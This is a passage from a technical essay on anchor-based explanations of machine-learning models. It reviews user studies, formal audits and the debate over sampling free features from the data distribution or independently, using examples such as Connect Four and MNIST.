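| Re-arrest | 83.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 14.4 |
| First photograph | 61.5 | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Second photograph | 68.4 | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 | 11.1 | 3.7 |

With anchors, students were nearly always right when they answered, and they answered faster than with LIME, but only about half as often. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough count of right and wrong answers per 100 cases. On the income data, students with LIME gave about 61 right answers and 28 wrong ones, while students with an anchor gave 43 right answers and no wrong ones. If a wrong answer does serious harm, the anchor is clearly better. On the re-arrest data, LIME did better. Students gave about 54 right answers with LIME and 24 with an anchor, and both groups gave about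 one wrong answer.

After a second explanation, the students' precision with anchors fell to 87.4% on the income data, slightly below the 89.9% with LIME, as they became more willing to answer. On the re-arrest data, precision with anchors stayed high at 95.8%, while precision with LIME fell from 98.1% to 72.9%.

Swings this large are to be expected in a small study. If 13 students saw an anchor for the re-arrest data and each faced ten cases, a coverage of 24.6% is about 32 answers, and a single mistake changes the precision by three percentage points. The gap on the first photograph, 93.0% against 57.5%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

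### The zebra without a head and the beagle under water

For images there is no comparable test on real data, and the evidence consists of examples. In the best-known example, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues took a photograph that the image classifier Inception V3 labels "zebra", kept the superpixels in the anchor and covered the others with a random picture. The classifier still output "zebra" about 95% of the time. The anchor contained neither the head nor all four legs, so the classifier evidently doesn't need them, although a person would probably look for both.

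In the 2018 paper, the same classifier labels an image as a beagle. Fixing a few patches of the dog keeps the prediction above 90% confidence even when the rest of the image shows water or sky, or gives the dog a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that attributes people would consider essential to a beagle are less essential to the network.

We can learn something about the classifier from these examples, but they don't meet the standard of predicting what it will do with new inputs. An anchor for a photograph consists of particular patches of that photograph, and no other photograph contains the same patches. Its coverage is a share of the altered copies of that photograph, so a user can't apply the rule to predict whether the classifier will recognise the next beagle. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the altered pictures look nothing like real ones, though they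 preferred them to grey patches because the explanations were more robust. In 2018 they added that the method of altering images "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images".

They also draw conclusions from anchors that go beyond prediction. From the beagle example, they infer that the network "focuses on" parts of the dog. One anchor for re-arrest is "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property", and from rules like this they infer that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions. High precision on real rows cannot establish which features the model uses, as these inferences require. If the model ignored race but used neighbourhood, and the two were correlated, a rule that named race could predict just as well. Their inference has support because they take the values of features the rule doesn't mention from another person's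 row, which breaks the link between race and neighbourhood.

### Counting every possible person

Other researchers have checked the precision that the anchor software reports by working from the model's internal structure instead of sampling. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, trained binarised neural networks on the same three tables. In such a network the weights and the signals between layers are all either 1 or −1, which makes it possible to write the whole network as a formula of true-or-false variables. A program called a model counter can then estimate how many combinations of feature values satisfy the formula. Dividing two such counts gives the precision of a rule:

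$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=\frac{\text{combinations that satisfy } A \text{ and get the same prediction as } x}{\text{combinations that satisfy } A}$$

The counter is itself approximate. Its formal guarantee allows each count to be wrong by a factor of up to 1.8, but errors in earlier trials of the program were only about 4%.

Narodytska and colleagues computed anchors at τ = 0.95 for 300 random inputs from each table. The software reported an average precision above 0.99 for every table. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 for the loans, 0.25 for re-arrest and 0.34 for income, so the income anchors had an average precision of about 0.65. When they counted only combinations that differed from the original input in at most half of the free features, the gaps shrank to 0.08 for the loans, 0.21 for re-arrest and 0.20 for income.

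They conclude that the software's estimates are too optimistic. This is true if every combination of values deserves equal weight, but the count includes people who don't exist, such as male wives. The weighting makes a large difference in the invented ship example. Two combinations contain a ship, one with water and one without, and the model outputs "boat" only for the first, so the counted precision of "ship" is 0.50. Its precision on the 500 actual ship pictures is 0.96. A user who wants to predict ordinary cases should prefer the 0.96 figure.

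### One exception is enough

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, set a stricter test. They translated boosted trees into a formula and gave a logic solver the conditions of an anchor together with the demand that the prediction be different. If the solver found any input that satisfied both, the anchor failed. This is the share of anchors that failed, for each dataset:

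| Dataset | Anchors with at least one exception | Average conditions in an anchor | Average conditions in a shortest rule without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| COMPAS (risk scores for defendants) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Re-arrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

These percentages don't measure how often a user would be wrong. Anchors are allowed some exceptions, so finding one somewhere in the input space doesn't contradict Ribeiro and colleagues' claims. The lengths are more informative. For German credit, an anchor leaves out about two thirds of the conditions that a rule without exceptions would need.

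Some exceptions are real, however. In a small example, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to sort animals into classes and generated an anchor for its classification of the pit viper as a reptile. The anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian.

This small model's formula is short enough to read. It uses seven features: tail, feathers, six legs, fins, backbone, milk and venom. Two of the anchor's four conditions are about hair and teeth, which the model never uses. "No hair" correlates with "no milk" because only mammals give milk, and most mammals have hair.

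On the predictive view, the two extra conditions do little harm. They may narrow the rule's scope somewhat, but they can't make a prediction wrong. But Lopardo and colleagues found the unused word "indie" in some anchors in their experiments, and they call its appearance misleading for the user. Someone who reads the pit viper's anchor will probably conclude that the model checks for hair.

### Ruling out the impossible inputs

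In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) examined how many of the solver's exceptions could occur in practice. They looked for regularities that always hold in a dataset, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They then repeated the logical test on 62 datasets and forbade the solver to use any input that broke one of these regularities.

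The share of anchors without an exception rose from 24.0% to 73.9% for decision lists (ordered series of if-then rules), from 13.9% to 73.0% for boosted trees, and from 6.6% to 70.1% for binarised networks. Most of the anchors that had failed did so only on inputs we have no reason to expect from the data. This result is the best answer defenders of anchors have to the two audits, and it comes from researchers who work on the logical methods.

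It doesn't help with correlated features, though. If all 500 ships in the invented collection were afloat, "every ship has water" would be one of the regularities. The solver could then no longer use a ship on land as an exception, and the rule "ship" would count as flawless. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues describe the same effect as an advantage. In their simplified census example, the model checks both marital status and relationship, but an explanation that contains "husband" can leave out "married" because "husband" implies it. The shorter explanation predicts equally well but omits a feature the model checks.

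### A test without "I don't know"

Anchors did less well in a second study with people. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, using short film reviews and the census data. They made three changes that bear on the 2018 results. Users had to answer every question. They also saw the same examples without explanations in a comparison round, so any improvement had to come from the explanations. The model was right on half the test cases and wrong on the other half, so a user who guessed the true label each time would score 50%.

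The last change matters a great deal for correlated features. In the ship example, anyone who guesses the true label predicts the model's output correctly 98% of the time without understanding the model. Suppose instead that half of the ship pictures in the test are of ships on land, which the model gets wrong. The rule "ship" is then right only half the time, while "water" is still always right.

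Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test. In the forward test, users studied 16 explained examples and then predicted the model's output for new inputs without looking back at them. In the counterfactual test, users saw an input with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the input. With both tests pooled, anchors raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for reviews, from a baseline of about 63%, and by 5.0 points for the census data, from about 71%. Neither change was statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points for the census data, which was significant, and by 1.0 point for reviews, which was not.

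The margins of error are wide. For anchors on the census data, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14, so a useful effect remains possible. In the forward test, users also had to remember what they had learned from 16 explanations, and some found this hard. More importantly, Hase and Bansal banned "I don't know" answers so that narrow explanations would not score well by applying to very few cases. The ban removed the main advantage that Ribeiro and colleagues claim for anchors, which is that people know when to stop predicting. Together, the two studies suggest that anchors help people avoid wrong answers more than they help them find right ones.

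In one item from the counterfactual test, the model classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The model classified this version as negative, but only 7 of 13 user responses across all the methods predicted that correctly. The anchor applies only while "bittersweet" is in the text, so it gave users no basis for predicting the classification after the word was removed.

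Hase and Bansal also asked users to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. They found no evidence that explanations with higher ratings led to more correct answers. This weakens the 2018 finding that 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors to LIME.

Replacing the students with language models would make such studies larger and cheaper, but a language model that can work out the answer from the input alone may score well with any explanation, including a useless one. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* sums up this new problem in its subtitle, "LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations".

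### When the data change

Defenders of the predictive view can accept that an anchor sometimes names a correlate. A correlate stops predicting well when the data change and it no longer occurs together with the cause. They can treat this as a limit on the rule's scope, like the limit set by its conditions. Every rule learned from data has such a limit. For example, a rule measured on holiday photographs may not hold for photographs taken in a shipyard.

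The rule doesn't include this limit. Suppose half the ships in a new collection are in dry dock. The precision of "ship" falls from 0.96 to 0.50, but its condition still holds for every picture of a ship, so a user who follows the rule will confidently predict "boat" each time. By Ribeiro and colleagues' own standard, this is the worst kind of failure, because the user doesn't realize they should withhold a prediction.

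A partial remedy is to report the sampling distribution along with the rule and to measure precision again whenever the inputs change. Precision compares the model's outputs with one another, so nobody has to label the new pictures. A small sample is enough to reveal a large drop. Among 30 new ship photographs, a rule with a precision of 0.96 should fail about once, and one with a precision of 0.50 about 15 times. But the check detects the failure only after the new pictures arrive. A user who knew that the model relied on water could have predicted it before anyone took a photograph in the dry dock.

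## The view that free features should be replaced independently

People who favour independent replacement think an explanation of a model should report what the model computes from its inputs, not how often those inputs occur together in the world. They think the search for an anchor should always test the model on inputs whose features have been replaced independently. In the ship example, putting the ship into pictures without water changes the output, which shows that the model relies on water even if no photographs of ships in dry dock are available.

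The clearest argument for this view comes from a dispute about SHAP. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) asked which values SHAP should give the features it drops while scoring the others. An anchor's free features raise the same question, so the argument applies to them almost unchanged.

### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing and colleagues start from a distinction in Judea Pearl's theory of causation between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Pearl writes *do* for setting a value. Most photographs that show a ship also show water, but pasting a ship into randomly selected photographs doesn't change the share that show water.

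Let *S* be the set of features that a rule fixes. Precision can then mean either of two things, the first under observation and the second under intervention:

$$P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\big)$$

To compare them, write an altered input as (*x*<sub>S</sub>, *z*<sub>F</sub>), where *x*<sub>S</sub> holds the fixed values and *z*<sub>F</sub> the values of the free features. Each precision is a sum over every possible *z*<sub>F</sub>:

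$$P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big)=\sum_{z_F}\mathbf{1}_{f(x_S,z_F)=f(x)}\;P(z_F\mid x_S)$$

$$P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\big)=\sum_{z_F}\mathbf{1}_{f(x_S,z_F)=f(x)}\;P(z_F)$$

The model enters both sums through the same term, which is 1 when the prediction stays the same. The sums differ only in how they weight each combination of free values. Observation weights it by how often it occurs together with *x*<sub>S</sub>, and intervention weights it by how often it occurs at all.

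Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs that somebody feeds to the algorithm. The two normally coincide, but separating them helps explain why setting a value leads to the weights *P*(*z*<sub>F</sub>).

1. Pick an object at random. Normally each input is a copy of the object's true feature, so the inputs follow the data distribution.
2. Setting *X*<sub>S</sub> to *x*<sub>S</sub> overwrites the copies of the fixed features. The object stays the same, and the free inputs still copy it.
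3. Nobody picked the object for having the values *x*<sub>S</sub>. Its free features therefore have the distribution they have across all objects, which is *P*(*z*<sub>F</sub>).

Observation keeps only the objects whose fixed features match *x*<sub>S</sub> and leaves all their feature values unchanged. These objects are no longer a random selection, so the correlation between the fixed and free features affects the result.

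Because *P*(*z*<sub>F</sub>) is a joint distribution, the free features stay dependent on one another and lose only their dependence on the fixed features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions of the corresponding quantities in SHAP agree only when the features are independent.

This argument's only causal assumption is that a program's inputs cause its output, which Janzing and colleagues admit sounds trivial. They don't have to know whether ships cause water to appear in photographs or the photographer's location causes both to appear.

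Their smallest example has two features, both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂. Take the input (1, 1) and the rule "*x*₂ = 1". Under observation, we keep only the rows where *x*₂ is 1. Since *x*₁ is also 1 in all of them, the rule's precision is 1. Under intervention, we keep all the rows and set *x*₂ to 1. *x*₁ is still 0 in half of them, so the precision is 0.5. The table also gives each feature's SHAP score, which is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over the two orders in which the features can become known.

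| Quantity, for the input (1, 1) | Observation | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of "*x*₁ = 1" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision of "*x*₂ = 1" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score of *x*₁ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SHAP score of *x*₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

Under observation, the feature the model ignores gets the same score as the feature it copies, and the two rules have the same precision and coverage.

Independent replacement prevents this in general. If the model ignores feature *j*, fixing *j* can't change any output, and so

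$$P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,do(X_{S\cup\{j\}}=x_{S\cup\{j\}})\big)=P\big(f(X)=f(x)\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\big)$$

This is why the exhaustive search for text never names an unused word, although the approximate one sometimes named "indie".

### Conditional notation, independent sampling

Ribeiro and colleagues call *D*(*z*|*A*) "the conditional distribution when the rule *A* applies". Read literally, this gives precision under observation. But they create their mixed table rows by the three steps above, taking a random row and writing the rule's values over it, so their sampling estimates precision under intervention.

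A condition like "FICO score of 649 or less" fixes only a range, so the sampler also has to choose a score to write into the row, and how it should choose remains open.

For text, the 2018 method doesn't use the words in the rule to choose substitutes, so "movie" has the same possible substitutes whether or not the rule fixes "bad". This makes the substitutes independent of the fixed words, but their distribution is not quite the formula's *P*(*z*<sub>F</sub>). The method replaces words one by one, which also breaks the links between the free words. It is also more likely to choose similar words, so the altered reviews stay close to the original. If a free "superb" becomes "excellent", the prediction will probably stay the same, and a rule that leaves out "superb" can pass even though the model relies on words of that kind.

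For images, the picture laid over the free superpixels doesn't depend on the fixed ones. This removes the correlation between a ship and the water around it, unless the overlaid picture is also a seascape.

Alibi, Seldon's software library, offers more choices for replacing free features. For text, Seldon's documentation lists the placeholder, similar words, and words predicted by a language model such as BERT. The language model bases its predictions on the rest of the sentence, including the fixed words, so after "not" it predicts words that usually follow "not". This approximates sampling from the data distribution. Changing this one setting therefore changes which kind of precision the library reports.

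The placeholder comes closer to a third option that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists, in which every absent feature takes one fixed reference value instead of being drawn from a distribution. Alibi usually fills each free superpixel in an image with its average colour, which is similar except that the reference value differs between superpixels. This may also leave evidence in place. A patch of blue water filled with its average colour is still blue, so a model that recognises water by its colour might make the same prediction.

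For tables, Alibi's documentation can be read either way. It defines precision as the chance of getting the same label for "other instances that satisfy the anchor predicates", which suggests observation. But it also describes holding the anchor's features constant and sampling the other features from a training set, which suggests intervention. When a user prepares the explainer, Alibi builds an index from each bin of a numerical feature to the training rows that fall in it. A program could use such an index to find real rows that satisfy a rule. If it returns those rows whole, it measures precision under observation, and a rule like "ship" can pass.

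Users can check which sampling method the software used, because Alibi stores example inputs with every anchor. If a rule fixes "husband" and some of the examples are unmarried or female, the software has overwritten random rows with the rule's values. If every example is a married man, it has drawn rows that already satisfy the rule. The original paper and the library can report different precisions for the same rule and model, and neither figure is labelled with the sampling method used.

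### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that whether intervention is right depends on what the explanation is for.

Chen and colleagues begin with an example that seems to count against observational scores. They trained a linear model on American health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so its interventional score is zero. Observational scores give BMI some of the credit for the features the model does use, because it correlates with them. They point out that this can be useful. If a company removes a sensitive feature such as race from its model, and the model recovers it from other columns, observational scores can reveal this, though Chen and colleagues concede that a plain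 analysis of correlations would too.

Chen and colleagues illustrate intervention with a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should describe the bank's own model. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then replaced up to ten features, one after another, with their average values in the data. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

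That result follows from arithmetic. In a linear model, the interventional score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where β<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight and μ<sub>i</sub> its average. Moving the feature to its average changes the log odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could do better. The same problem affects the experiments of Janzing and colleagues. They compared the two kinds of score on linear models, over 1,000 runs with simulated data and 1,000 with smartphone measurements of human movement, and found the interventional scores more accurate. But the standard of accuracy was the formula above. These tests show how far the observational scores stray from what a linear model computes. They can't persuade someone who doubts that this is the right thing to report.

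Real applicants also can't change one column at a time. Someone who pays off a debt may see their credit score rise as well. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticizes many methods for ignoring such effects between features, and proposes scores that include them if the user supplies a causal diagram. Janzing and colleagues deliberately leave these effects out, because their intervention changes the model's inputs and not the applicant's life. An anchor found by independent replacement leaves them out too. It describes how the bank's model responds to a form, so an applicant who reads it as advice on what to do may be disappointed.

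Chen and colleagues illustrate the use of observational scores with a case where the goal is to learn about genes rather than the model. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores. With observational scores, genes that the Lasso had dropped could still score well if they correlated with the ones it kept, which helps a biologist choose genes for further tests.

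Defenders of independent replacement have a good answer to this, based partly on work by Chen and colleagues, who replaced the Lasso with an elastic net. An elastic net tends to keep correlated features together, and the interventional scores then spread credit across them as well. The problem was that the Lasso had dropped genes that matter. It seems better to fit a model that keeps those genes than to explain the Lasso as if it used them.

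Chen and colleagues think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model. Three years later, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the debate as ongoing. It also notes that the observational approach has a practical disadvantage, because someone has to estimate how the features depend on one another. Independent replacement avoids this step because it needs only rows to draw from.

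### A mask that draws a cat

Independent replacement combines feature values regardless of whether they could occur together, so it queries the model on inputs unlike any in its training data. The model may behave differently on these unrealistic inputs than on real ones. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) counts this drawback among the important differences between the two approaches.

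With images, the filling can even create evidence that the original did not contain. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with an all-black image in their work on Merlin-Arthur classifiers. Fixing a cat-shaped set of pixels and filling the rest with random noise produces a black cat against a noisy background, and a classifier detects a cat. The outline becomes visible because the noise is drawn independently of the fixed pixels. A filling that took those pixels into account would probably be black too, and the cat would disappear.

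The cat is an illustration, but something similar happened with a real photograph of a bird. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) reprints the results of four related algorithms that look for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classification "bird" while the other pixels are random. All four found a set whose outline forms a new bird's head. These sets met the algorithms' objective, because drawing a bird was the way to keep the classification with the fewest pixels.

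An anchor can have high precision and still have this problem, because the outline of the fixed patches appears in every altered copy. Superpixels make the problem less likely, because the search can only combine predefined patches, often a few dozen or fewer, while an algorithm that selects single pixels can select almost any shape.

Unrealistic inputs also let a dishonest developer manipulate the explanation. Suppose a bank's model refuses loans by neighbourhood when an application looks genuine, and by income alone when it contains an odd combination of values. If most of the altered rows look odd, the anchor will be a rule about income. Wäldchen and colleagues list published demonstrations of this trick against LIME, SHAP and several other methods. The manipulated model gives the same outputs as the original on real data, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't expose it.

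### Connect Four with hidden colours

Wäldchen and colleagues looked for a way to leave features out without inventing values for them. They trained neural networks to play Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. During training they hid the colours of randomly chosen pieces, so missing colours were a normal part of the networks' input. The input still showed which fields were occupied, and therefore which moves were legal.

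They trained one agent with every colour visible, one with up to half of them hidden, and one with up to all of them hidden. Each agent then played 1,000 games at each of three levels against a program that chooses moves by simulating games. They also checked how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent would have chosen.

| Colours hidden in training | Wins against 500 simulations | Wins against 1,000 simulations | Wins against 2,000 simulations | Perfect moves found (of 41) |
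|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training an agent with hidden colours clearly makes it a weaker player. But when colours were hidden during play, the agent trained with every colour visible fell towards the level of random play, while the agent trained with up to half of them hidden still beat random play even with no colours at all. Both agents played the same game with the same colours hidden, and differed only in whether they had been trained with hidden colours. This is good evidence that a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs can be a poor guide to how it handles familiar ones.

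The game also allows explanations to be checked against a likely reason for a move, which is rarely possible with photographs. When an agent completes a line of four, the other three pieces in the line are presumably the reason for its move. Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 final positions in which the agent's confidence in the winning move was at least 90%, and tested whether an explanation ranked those three pieces highest. Scores from the same family as SHAP, computed by hiding colours, generally identified at least two of the three in at least 75% of positions.

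Hiding more than half of the colours made these scores worse, even for the agent that had trained on such positions. Its output was essentially random in many of them. With so little information there is no sensible move to learn, and the training did not push the agent towards expressing uncertainty. Training on such positions is therefore not enough, and the researchers suggest adding an option to answer "I don't know".

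They also tested a method similar to anchors that searches for a small set of pieces whose colours are enough to preserve the agent's move. It found the three pieces less often than the SHAP-like scores did. When the set had to be small, it often picked pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason.

A final tournament compared explanation methods by how well the agent played with them. Each method explained the move that the agent trained with up to half the colours hidden would make, and the agent then had to move seeing only the half of the colours that the method ranked highest. After 1,000 games for each pairing, the search for sufficient pieces tied for first with DeepShap and Guided Backprop, two fast methods that trace scores back through the network. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the input, came last, possibly because those copies aren't valid positions.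 The search for sufficient pieces was thus among the best methods for keeping the agent's play strong, but it was less good at finding the winning line.

The ranking did not include anchors, so it provides no direct evidence about them. The approach also requires control over training. Someone who has to explain the agent that wins 91.0% of its games against the strongest opponent learns little from an explanation of the agent that wins 49.7%.

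### The model's own behaviour

Defenders of independent replacement can accept all of this and reply that what a model does on strange inputs is still its behaviour. The function *f* has an output for every input, realistic or not. If a cat-shaped outline in a field of noise is enough for a classifier to output "cat", then the classifier responds to outlines, and its owner should know that. Models in use also meet inputs that nobody anticipated. On this view, an explanation based only on realistic inputs leaves out how the model would behave on the rest.

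The reply works against the charge that such explanations are false, but less well against the charge that they answer a different question. The user asked why the classifier labelled this photograph "bird". The photograph shows a head in one place, and the mask forms another head somewhere else. The second head would also be enough for the classifier to give that label, but that isn't what happened when it processed the photograph.

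How much this matters depends on the data. In a table, many of the mixed rows are merely rare, like the married 19-year-old student, and a model's prediction for a rare case is useful. The reply is weakest for images, because almost every image with another picture laid over it is unlike anything in the training data.

A rule can have high precision under observation and low precision under intervention either because it names a correlate rather than a cause, or because the model behaves oddly on combinations that never occur. The altered inputs on which the prediction changed help to distinguish these cases. If the rule "ship" fails on pictures of ships on land, the failure counts against the rule, because such ships exist. But if a rule about income fails only on records that combine "male" with "wife", the failure is probably not a flaw in the rule.

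## The view that free features should be sampled from the data distribution

People who favour sampling from the data distribution think a guarantee about a model is worth having only for inputs the model will receive. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use this argument against anchors. Training gives us a reason to trust a model on inputs like its training data, but altered inputs usually follow some other distribution, so an explanation built from the model's outputs on them can be overconfident.

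This kind of sampling also deals with the dishonest bank from the last section, whose model refuses loans by neighbourhood when an application looks genuine and by income when it looks odd. If every altered application looks genuine, the model always decides by neighbourhood. An anchor based on income then fails, unless income and neighbourhood are closely correlated.

### Predicting from partial information

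Wang and colleagues treat the free features as missing values. They ask what the model would probably predict from all the features of a case when we know only the fixed ones. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues had already asked this in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019), because doctors who share a classifier may order different tests and leave it with missing values. Filling every gap with an average ignores the information that the known values carry about the missing ones.

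Khosravi and colleagues hid random features from a logistic regression and compared ways to handle the missing values. On a collection of DNA sequences with 60% of the features missing, averaging over likely values gave an accuracy score (weighted F1) of 76.6, against 66.2 for filling in the mean. But on the census data with 80% missing, filling in the lowest or highest value did slightly better than averaging.

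In the notation of the last section, *x*<sub>S</sub> stands for the fixed values and *z*<sub>F</sub> for the free ones. The *same-decision probability* (SDP) of a set of fixed features is

$$\mathrm{SDP}(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{z_F\sim P(z_F\mid x_S)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x_S,z_F)=f(x)}\right]$$

This is the same as precision under observation, and recent theoretical work often uses the idea. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) compares *x* with a random input that agrees with it on the chosen features, and *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) draws from the data distribution restricted to matching inputs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) draws the free features from "a distribution" *D*, which need not be the data distribution.

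The SDP counts only whether the prediction stays the same, so a case that the model barely classifies as "boat" counts as much as one where it is almost certain. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer the *expected prediction* (EP), which averages the model's confidence. If *g* is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for *x*, then

$$\mathrm{EP}(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{z_F\sim P(z_F\mid x_S)}\left[g(x_S,z_F)\right]$$

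EP is also easier to compute than SDP. Finding the exact SDP is NP-hard even for very simple models of the data, so no known method is fast in every case. EP can be computed quickly for some combinations of classifier and data model.

A high EP guarantees a minimum SDP. Let *T* be the probability at which the model switches to this class, usually 0.5, and let *U* be the highest probability it can give while *x*<sub>S</sub> stays fixed. Cases that keep the prediction contribute at most *U* to the average, and the others contribute less than *T*. So EP is below SDP · *U* + (1 − SDP) · *T*, and rearranging gives

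$$\mathrm{SDP}(x_S)>\frac{\mathrm{EP}(x_S)-T}{U-T}$$

With an EP of 0.8, *T* = 0.5 and *U* = 1, the prediction stays the same in more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases. If the model's confidence is at most 0.9 when those features are fixed (*U* = 0.9), this lower bound rises to 0.3/0.4 = 75%. Guaranteeing 95% with *U* = 1 requires an EP of 0.975.

For the invented ship collection, suppose the model gives "boat" a probability of 1 when there is water and 0 when there isn't. The EP of "ship" is then 0.96. The formula guarantees an SDP above 0.92, and the true SDP is 0.96. The bound is lower because it allows for failures just below the threshold, whereas the model gives a ship on land a probability of 0.

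### Precision first, coverage second

Wang and colleagues define a *probabilistic sufficient explanation* as the set of at most *k* features with the highest EP. If several sets tie, they take the one whose values are most common in the data. An anchor search instead looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches τ.

This difference matters when features are correlated. With *k* = 1, the search by Wang and colleagues correctly returns "water", which has an EP of 1.00, rather than "ship", which has an EP of 0.96. The anchor search returned "ship" under the same sampling.

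The protection fails when the model relies on several features. For example, a model might check five patches along the bottom of a picture and output "boat" if at least three show water. Half the pictures contain a ship. Each patch independently shows water with probability 0.9 if there is a ship and 0.1 if there isn't. Fixing one watery patch keeps the prediction "boat" with probability 0.90, while fixing the ship keeps it with probability 0.99. The ship is the best single feature, even though the model doesn't use it, because it predicts the five patches better than any one patch does.

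### How a circuit draws the free features

This approach requires a way to draw the free features given the fixed ones. Wang and colleagues use a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of additions and multiplications that computes the probability of a combination of feature values. The bottom nodes are simple distributions for single features. A product node multiplies the probabilities of separate groups of features, as if they were independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of several such products, which lets the circuit represent correlations.

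A circuit for the ship collection needs only one sum node with two branches. The "sea" branch has a weight of 0.48, and its pictures always contain both a ship and water. The "other" branch has a weight of 0.52. Its pictures never contain water, and 20 in 520 contain a ship. To draw a picture that contains a ship, the program goes through these steps:

1. In each branch, find the probability of a ship and ignore the water. This gives 1 and 20/520.
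2. Multiply by the branch weights, which gives 0.48 and 0.02.
3. Choose a branch in proportion to these numbers, so "sea" has a probability of 0.48/0.50 = 0.96.
4. Draw the water from the chosen branch.

The circuit surrounds 96% of the ships with water, exactly as in the data. A larger circuit repeats the choice at its many sum nodes, but sampling is still fast. Wang and colleagues drew 10,000 samples in about a second.

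### Threes and fives

Their main comparison with anchors used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They reduced the images to black and white pixels and trained six decision trees to tell 3s from 5s, which the trees did with 98.63% accuracy. They also trained a circuit to model the images.

For 50 random test images, they computed anchors at τ = 0.95 and sufficient explanations of several sizes, then measured how well each explanation kept the prediction on 10,000 samples from the circuit. The last two columns of the table convert their average log-probabilities into shares, assuming natural logarithms and about 12,000 training images of the two digits.

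| Explanation | SDP | Typical share of digits with these pixel values | Expected matches in 12,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.66 | 3.7% | about 450 |
| Sufficient explanation, same size as the anchor | 0.86 | 4.7% | about 570 |
| Sufficient explanation, up to 10 pixels | 0.99 | 0.09% | about 11 |
| Sufficient explanation, up to 20 pixels | 1.00 | 0.005% | fewer than 1 |
| Sufficient explanation, up to 30 pixels | 1.00 | 0.0008% | fewer than 1 |

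An SDP of 0.66 is poor for a choice between two digits, where a coin flip would be right half the time. With the same number of pixels, the sufficient explanations did much better and were slightly more common. Using 10 pixels removed almost all the remaining errors, but the typical explanation then applied to about a fortieth as many digits as an anchor did.

Wang and colleagues conclude that anchors are "quite overconfident". I think the result is strong evidence that the anchor software's images misrepresent handwriting, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap. The figures of 0.95 and 0.66 come from different samples, so both can be correct. Which one matters to a user depends on how well the circuit models real 3s and 5s. The circuit is a learned model, with 5,916 parameters for images of 784 pixels. The sufficient explanations also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues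 used the same circuit to search for them and then to score the results.

Real digits would provide a more independent test. A typical anchor matches about 450 of them, so one could run the classifier on all the matches and count how many get the same prediction. An explanation with 30 pixels would usually have no matches to test.

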